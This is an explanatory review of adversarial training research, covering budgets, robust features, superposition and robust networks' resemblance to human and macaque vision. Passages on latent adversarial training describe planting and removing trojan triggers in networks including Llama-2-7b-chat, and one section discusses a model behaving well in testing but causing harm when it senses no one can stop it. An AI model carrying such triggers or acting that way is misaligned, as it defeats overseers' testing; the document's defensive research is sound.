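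No budget fully avoids the problem if the distance doesn't match the task. Suppose the smallest change that turns a given 3 into a 5 has size 0.35, while a thicker pen stroke that leaves it a 3 has size 0.5. Any budget large enough to include the thicker stroke also includes the 5. Avoiding this would require a distance under which every image of a 3 is closer to all other 3s than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, one could classify any image perfectly by picking the nearest example.

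In a photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, although random noise of the same size doesn't change what the image shows. A model robust to every change of that size would therefore misclassify some images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this problem hasn't yet appeared on complex images because no model is robust to changes that large. However, a human study of CIFAR-10 found that some images altered within the usual limit no longer have a recognizable class.

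### Failures in text

Small changes are an even worse description of what can go wrong with text, because deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore used people as the adversary. Their AI safety group, Redwood Research, chose a harmless task to stand in for one where a single failure could be catastrophic. A language model suggested continuations of a text, and a classifier had to block any in which someone was injured.

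Contractors, some using a software tool, searched for injurious continuations that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these failures to the training data. After several rounds, the time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text did not decline.

The result is encouraging because the adversary could write anything, and training seems to have added robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. But doubling the search time falls far short of the reliability that Ziegler and colleagues were aiming for. At the final unaided pace, 100 contractors would still find a failure about every 26 seconds. Search time also depends on the skill and habits of the people searching, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any other group.

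### Changing activations instead of inputs

A failure may depend on an input that no one thinks of trying. *Latent adversarial training* tries to get around this by letting the adversary change a network's internal activations. Write the network as an early part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns these into an answer. Then the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

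Standard adversarial training adds the change to the input $x_i$ rather than to the activations. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase, and one direction in its activations signals that the phrase is present. An adversary working on activations can push along that direction without having to guess the phrase, as an adversary working on inputs would. Training then teaches the later layers to behave well even when the signal is present.

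Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* by planting *trojans* in networks, hidden rules that make a network respond wrongly to a particular trigger. They then trained the networks further on clean data with either kind of adversary, at many strengths. They plotted the best available combinations of clean and robust performance as curves and compared the areas under them.

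On ImageNet, latent training improved this area by 68% more than standard adversarial training did, both for 18 attacks that neither method had trained on and for trojans triggered by an image patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, the advantage was only 1.5%. Training on small pixel changes made most of the networks less robust to the 18 new attacks, a more pessimistic result than Kang and colleagues' for the same kind of training.

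The advantage was also small for text classification. On Redwood's injury data, latent training improved the area by 1.1% more than standard training for human-written failures and by 1.0% more for trojans. Two text-generation experiments tested the removal of the same eight trojans from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model by current standards, using different training data. Latent training did better in one and worse in the other. Every method tested made a trojan more firmly established under some settings.

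Latent training is sensitive to which layer the adversary may change, and the size of an allowed change has no obvious meaning. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, which is harder for a developer who has no examples of the relevant failures. A small region around ordinary activations may not contain the state that a trigger produces, while a large one may contain states that no input can produce. A large region may also contain states in which the text really does describe an injury, and the model would learn to ignore the injury.

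A successor, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), gives the adversary a specific target. For each harmful request, the training data include a harmless response and a harmful one. The adversary changes the activations to make the harmful response more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the model learns to do the reverse despite the change. A separate loss on benign requests, with no adversary present, helps preserve the model's other abilities. The developer still doesn't need to know which input would trigger a failure, but does need to know what kind of harmful behaviour to prevent.

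### Can a search over meanings be complete?

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, argue that adversarial training must eventually search over inputs that differ in meaning. They worry that a system could behave well in testing but cause serious harm in a rare situation, such as when its input suggests that no one can stop it. Changing pixels within a fixed budget or substituting listed words in ordinary training examples would not produce this situation. The adversary would need to construct it, and a judge would need to recognize the resulting behaviour as harmful.

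The usual objection to searching for every serious failure of a model is that nobody could know when the search was finished. An adversary with access to the model's activations, or with more computing power than the model, might find them all. But as with attacks on images, a search that finds nothing new may just be a poor one. Go-playing agents trained against known attacks, for instance, have lost to new ones. Certified methods can cover every case in a set of pixel changes because the set and the correct answer have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful behaviour in an arbitrary situation.

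Random testing gives only a weak bound on the failure rate. If none of a million independent tests drawn from real use fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A model used a billion times could still fail about 3,000 times. An adversary usually finds rare failures much faster than random testing, but if it finds none, that doesn't bound the failure rate, because we don't know what share of the failures it can reach.

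*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that gradient descent would always leave inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling, that more computing power alone would not remove them, and that a powerful intelligence could find them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably make a large enough network with enough data robust to adversarial perturbations. The essay leans cautiously towards Christiano. But his prediction was about altered versions of natural images, so even if it is right, it doesn't settle whether training can cover new situations.

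A reader's comment on the essay adds that adversarial training needs correct labels as well as a set of allowed attacks. One can assume that a slightly altered photograph keeps its label. But when a situation is unlike any in the training data, someone has to judge it individually, which is slow and expensive, and people may misjudge cases that a strong adversary has selected.

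## How does adversarial training change a network's internal features?

Even a narrow uncertainty set can change what a network learns. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on patterns that a small change to the image can reverse, and the features it learns instead are often more useful for new tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the network ends up with fewer features and how closely robust networks resemble each other.

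### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed change:

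$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For a linear feature $w\cdot x$, an L2 change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the correlation with the label by $\varepsilon$ times the length of $w$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 and weights of length 2 drops to −0.5, so it is non-robust. One with a correlation of 0.3 and weights of length 0.2 drops only to 0.2. Ordinary training favours the first feature because it predicts better on unaltered images. Both features have variance 1, so images vary less in the direction of the first feature's longer weights (a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 5), and a small change in that direction has a large effect on the feature.

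### Two experiments with altered training data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took a network that they had adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5, and then built a new training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and record the robust network's activations in the layer before the output.
2. Start from another training image chosen at random, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
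3. Give the result the label "cat".

Features that the robust network uses now match the label. Other features mostly come from the random starting image, so they don't predict anything. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without an adversary. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All the accuracies below are on the original test set:

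| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network far more robust, though still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. The control shows that the editing procedure doesn't create robustness by itself.

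The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then used that class as the new label. To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this data still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

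A stricter version of the experiment shifted every label by one class, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animal would call test cats deer and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. The tiny changes to the training images must therefore have carried information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

### Are adversarial examples always features?

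*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that an attack towards a random class may also add a small amount of that class's robust features. A linear classifier using only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the test set when trained on the random-label data. When trained on the shifted-label data, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The 63.3% result on the random-label data therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but the 43.7% result on the shifted-label data stands.

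In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that lack useful features. Nakkiran searched for L2 changes that fool one network while ten others still give the right answer. These changes fooled a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). In a repeat of the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on these examples got 2.8% of the original test labels right, while one trained on PGD examples got 33.2%.

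Adversarial examples can also come from overfitting. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and gave 10% of them wrong labels. A linear classifier can withstand very large changes to these images. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly every wrong label, it failed under changes of 0.01 per pixel.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing overfitting and similar faults won't remove every adversarial example.

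Non-robust features may also be useful only for supervised training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust dataset reached at least 79% of the accuracy of those trained on natural images under every method, while networks trained on the non-robust dataset reached as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised classification, which is consistent with the claim that supervised classifiers use them. But they had extracted the features from supervised networks, so other methods may use different non-robust features that this test would not detect.

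### Superposition

The definitions so far concern patterns in images and say nothing about how a network stores them. A layer with 20 neurons has room for 20 features at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Let $h$ be the layer's activations, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

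$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the *interference* from other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference is usually small and the network can cancel it with a threshold. An adversary can change many features slightly at once so that their interference adds up. If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squares of one direction's overlaps with all 100, including itself, sum to 100/20 = 5. An adversary with a fixed L2 budget for changing feature strengths can then move any one pre-threshold reading √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it could without overlap.

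Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability and may be the main one. Their toy network compresses 100 inputs into 20 hidden values and is trained to reconstruct the inputs. With sparser inputs, the network stored more features per dimension and was generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

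Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because its true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks, using the same number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks' activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

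Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their small synthetic networks, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks that PGD found were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Nakkiran's black and white images fit the view that superposition isn't necessary, since a network has little need for superposition when a task has two easily separated classes.

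### Does robust training leave fewer features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment used the same toy network, with 100 inputs and 20 dimensions, but scaled 30 inputs up to a maximum of 6.0 and the other 70 down to a maximum of 0.2 to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

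The match is exact, but the set-up made it likely. The adversary's budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 for the sparsest data. That is more than four times the largest value a small input can take, so the adversary could erase or fake any small input. Dropping them also adds little to the loss, because the reconstruction error is squared. Elimadi acknowledges that copying inputs is much simpler than classifying real data, and that the result still needs testing in real networks.

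Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, had already found a less uniform pattern in image classifiers. They used sparse autoencoders to compute each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation, and then an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, $F$ is about 2.6.

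Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. The number could double on tasks with two classes and fall by up to 60% on tasks with ten, especially in early layers. Very small networks lost features on every task, while large single-layer networks gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in late layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width.

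They conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't. Some results don't fit this conclusion. For example, the feature count in some networks rose under weak adversarial training and fell under strong training. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers.

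Limited capacity may explain part of the conflict with the toy models, which have five inputs for every dimension. A ResNet-18 also needs much more capacity to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes than CIFAR-10's ten, so scarce capacity could explain Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result.

The toy network also cannot gain features, because its task is to copy a fixed list of inputs and it can only keep or drop each one. A classifier can combine pixels into new features, such as several detectors for the same object. Adversarial training could therefore remove non-robust features from every network and still increase the total number of features in networks with room for new robust ones.

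The two studies also differ in what they measure. Elimadi counts the inputs that the network still represents, whereas $F$ depends on how evenly activation is spread. In the example with one dominant feature, removing that feature leaves three with equal shares, so $F$ rises from 2.6 to 3 even though the network has lost a feature.

Bereska and colleagues suggest training one sparse autoencoder jointly on an ordinary network and its robust counterpart to see which features robust training removes, keeps or adds. Attacking each feature separately would then show whether the removed ones were non-robust. Until someone does this, the claim that robust training works by dropping non-robust features rests mainly on toy models and on the edited datasets of Ilyas and colleagues.

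### Are robust features more reusable?

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, reused ImageNet networks on 12 other image-classification tasks. In one test they froze the network and trained only a new linear output layer. In the other they continued training the whole network. These are some of the accuracies:

| Task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
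|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The robust networks did better on average, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. With frozen features, the two CIFAR tasks accounted for more than half of the total gain. Retraining the whole network reduced the average advantage to about 0.8 points, so an ordinary network can make up most of the difference with enough training on the new task.

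The best training budget also varied by task. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images are tiny and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network, so they contain little fine texture for its features to detect. When they shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the differences between tasks mostly disappeared. A robust network's features are therefore more reusable mainly when the new task doesn't need the details that adversarial training taught the network to ignore.

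### Do robust networks become alike?

If good worst-case performance required a particular internal structure, networks with different designs should develop that structure when trained for that performance. Similarity between robust networks would then be early evidence that training can determine a network's internal structure. It would also let researchers apply findings from one network to others.

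Measuring how similar two networks are is difficult because the features they detect often occur together. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects their tails. Both respond to the same photographs, so a standard comparison rates them as similar. To tell them apart, one can adjust a picture of a toucan until the first network's activations match those for a cat. This adds ears but no tail, so the second network doesn't respond.

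Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, applied this method to networks trained on ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between nine ordinary designs was 0.67 on normal photographs but much lower on the adjusted images. Similarity on the adjusted images rose with adversarial robustness, and the team concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar result for four designs trained on CIFAR-10.

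Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and more datasets. On the adjusted images, robust networks were again more alike. On normal photographs, more robust networks had more similar internal activations for ImageNet, but not consistently for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet. The networks' predictions agreed less often as robustness rose. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this, since networks that make more errors have more ways to disagree.

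Much of the disagreement came from the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a newly trained one, agreement between robust networks rose above that between ordinary networks, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. Adversarial training thus seems to constrain which features a network extracts more than how it uses them. The robust networks learned from the same images with the same kind of perturbation, so their similarity may partly reflect the shared data.

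### Cleaner features or a model of the data?

Even if the networks converged completely, that wouldn't show which features they had converged on. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water, and the background covers so much of the picture that small pixel changes can't remove it. The background can therefore be a robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, even though changing it doesn't change the type of bird. A model of how the data arise would have to distinguish the bird from its surroundings and predict what happens when only one of them changes.

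The experiments are good evidence that adversarial training selects features that small changes to the input can't easily reverse. Whether the network ends up with fewer features depends on the network and the task. None of the experiments tests whether a network can predict the effect of changing something in the scene, such as the bird or the background, so they don't show that robust networks contain a causal model.

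In one case that Ilyas and colleagues solved mathematically, adversarial training makes the model of the data worse. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With enough data, ordinary maximum-likelihood training recovers both the means and the covariance. Training against L2 changes (in a slightly simplified form of the problem) still recovers the means, but learns the covariance

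$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, a direction with a true variance of 1 gets a learned variance of 1.19, while one with a true variance of 0.01 gets 0.137, almost 14 times too much. The classifier divides by these variances when it weighs the evidence, so it reduces the weight on the second direction by 93% and on the first by only 16%. The false covariance is what makes the classifier robust, because it plays down the direction in which a small change would do the most damage.

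## Are robust networks closer to human vision?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes that people barely notice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) inferred that robust networks should therefore be closer to human vision than ordinary ones, and most direct comparisons support this. But robust classifiers still disagree with people about many unusual images, and among robust networks, the more robust ones don't reliably agree with people more.

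### Gradients that look like objects

Researchers can see what a classifier responds to by computing the gradient of its loss with respect to every pixel and displaying the result as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that people can make much more sense of these pictures when the network is robust. A related test changes a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for another class. If the network is robust, a photograph of a bird changed towards "frog" gains features that people associate with frogs. Researchers call gradients with these properties *perceptually aligned*, and they mostly judge the alignment by eye.

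Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether aligned gradients can also produce robustness. They trained networks to have such gradients, without showing them any adversarial examples. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\sum_k\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_k,\;g(x,k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)_k$ is the score for class $k$, and $g(x,k)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The penalty grows with the angle between the gradient and this direction. A simple choice of $g$ points from the image to the average of all training images in class $k$. A better choice uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. This $g$ is the direction that makes a noisy image look more like class $k$, minus the direction that makes it look more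 natural in general.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

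Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 made the gradients visibly more aligned and raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 22.5% to 55.4%. Adding the penalty to TRADES also raised its accuracy under L-infinity attack, from 43.5% to 45.8%. Aligned gradients can therefore cause robustness as well as result from it.

The penalty probably works by pointing the gradient along real differences between classes. People notice these differences too, but human perception may not be the reason the penalty works. Suppose two classes are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a linear classifier has weights (1, 3), which are also its gradient. It classifies both centres correctly, but its boundary is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, from each. Turning the weights to point straight from one class to the other raises that distance to 1, so an L2 adversary needs a change about three times as large. This calculation uses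 only the positions of the classes. The class averages in the table also gave most of the robustness to L2 attacks, although they are a crude guide to what people see.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Gradients show what a network responds to. Different images that produce the same internal activations show which differences don't affect it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used the procedure behind the robust dataset in the previous section, adjusting one image until its activations nearly matched those of a second. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first image, but with a robust network it looked like the second, even when the second image came from a class absent from the training data.

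Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started each reconstruction from random noise and asked other people whether the result looked more like the original photograph or the noise. For three robust ImageNet networks, people chose the photograph 93% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for ordinary networks of the same designs. Noise is easy to reject, but people also matched 88% to 97% of the robust networks' reconstructions to the right original among three similar photographs. Network design mattered too. On CIFAR-10, people chose the photograph over the noise 99% of the time for one robust network and 39% for another, although the networks' robust accuracies were only 4.5 points apart.

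These reconstructions are whatever gradient descent finds. Nanda and colleagues also searched for the worst case, an image that matches the original's activations but looks as different from the original as possible. An automatic measure of visual similarity rated 42% to 56% of the robust ImageNet networks' usual reconstructions as closer to the photograph than to the noise, compared with 0.3% to 14% of the worst-case images. The measure is much stricter than human judgment, and nobody showed the worst-case images to people, so the true size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, images that look plainly different can evidently still produce matching activations in robust networks.

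In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues ran a similar test at many stages of each network. In the study of perception, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A *model metamer* is an image made by adjusting noise until it produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. Feather and colleagues kept only the model metamers that the network put in the same class as the natural image, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories.

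People did little better than chance at recognizing metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize for all five vision networks tested, but training with random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results. Even so, people could not fully recognize late-stage metamers from any network.

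There is a reason why adversarial training might solve only part of the problem. It teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, but doesn't directly stop the network from ignoring things that people notice. Much of what remains seems to be peculiar to each network, because when people can't recognize one network's metamers, other networks usually can't either. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, therefore matched the activations of several networks at once. With robust convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, this gave recognizable images even for late layers. With robust transformers, a newer design, the images looked natural but were hard to recognize. (Other networks did the recognizing in this study, so it is weaker evidence about people.)

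### Steering perception and neurons

If a robust network responds to the same features as a brain, images designed to change the network's response should change the brain's response too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as evidence that this works for human perception. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to groups of neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects.

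In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. They recorded a macaque's neurons while it looked at 800 photographs, then fitted a linear model to predict each recording site's response from a network's activations. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from changes that should suppress a site's response to changes that should increase it. They showed the altered photographs to the same macaque the next day.

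At the five most reliable sites, the average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second macaque, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Ten sites in two animals is a small sample, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment by the same group. It used five macaques and ten networks, and the adversarially trained networks again controlled neurons consistently.

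Similar differences appear in models of the human brain. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), an imperceptible change to an image could greatly alter the response that an ordinary network predicted for a face-selective area. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) scanned people while they listened to sounds designed to make a robust and an ordinary network predict different responses. The robust network's predictions were much better in every region of auditory cortex they tested, an advantage that did not appear at all with natural sounds.

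In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can predict neurons well but control them badly. Suppose that a neuron responds only to the first of two independent image features. Across natural images, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. A fitted model with weights (1, 3) gives the second feature far too much weight, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron's responses because the second feature hardly varies. To control the neuron, however, an experimenter changes the image in the direction of the model's weights. Most of that change is in the second feature, which does not affect the neuron, so the neuron's response changes by only a tenth of the predicted amount.

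Adversarial training may help here because it makes a network rely less on features that vary little in natural images, as in the Gaussian example at the end of the previous section.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Most of this evidence shows that robust networks are more like human vision than ordinary networks are. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks also put the boundaries between categories where people do. They used *controversial stimuli*, images designed to make two models give conflicting answers.

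Good classifiers mostly agree with each other and with people on ordinary photographs. If two classifiers agree on 99% of photographs, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten that could show which one is closer to human judgment. Every controversial image, meaning one that the two classifiers label differently, can show this, because a person who has to choose between the two labels must contradict one of the classifiers. Controversial images are therefore a severe test of whether a classifier shares people's categories.

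A 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had already tried this with small images. When it set a robust network against an ordinary one, people tended to side with the robust one. When both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognizable. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For two classifiers $f$ and $h$ and two classes $A$ and $B$, they looked for an image $x$ that minimizes

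$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log h(B\mid x)$$

The expression is near zero only when $f$ confidently classifies the image as $A$ and $h$ confidently classifies it as $B$. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

The experiment used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and eight classes, such as golden retriever, lion and race car. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty participants each saw 168 images, so ten people judged each image. They chose between the two classifiers' answers and stated how confident they were.

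| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people on images that targeted it | Agreement with people on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 64.6% to 72.0% |

The last column gives the range across all four classifiers. On the targeted images, a participant's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, they found a weak positive relationship with human judgments for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and no statistically significant relationship for the other two.

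The four scores had to average about 50% however human-like the classifiers were, because each choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. But one classifier could have scored far higher than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, with realistic variation between people, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images that targeted it. None of the real classifiers came close. The result therefore shows that a search can find confident errors in each of them, but not how common such errors are.

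The images that targeted other classifiers are more informative here, because nothing forces the average to 50%. The four classifiers did better than chance on them, so part of the failure is specific to the targeted classifier. They still did worse than the majority of other participants. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share an alternative set of boundaries either.

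Reznik et al. tested only robust classifiers, so their results don't rule out that adversarial training brought these networks closer to human vision. All of these classifiers used the same kind of L-infinity budget, whereas Engstrom et al. and Nanda et al. used L2 budgets.

### Are more human-like networks more robust?

Among the 17 additional classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size. Feather and colleagues had found something similar with metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognizability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They concluded that something about adversarial training other than the robustness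 itself makes metamers more recognizable.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) covered a wider range of networks, comparing the robust accuracy of 118 models with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests of similarity to biological vision. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% at the smallest attack budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at larger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

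A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Some of these compare a network's responses to textures with those of neurons in early visual cortex. Others measure how often a network classifies by shape when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture. With 106 benchmarks, some strong correlations could arise by chance. The largest attack budget was also only 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet.

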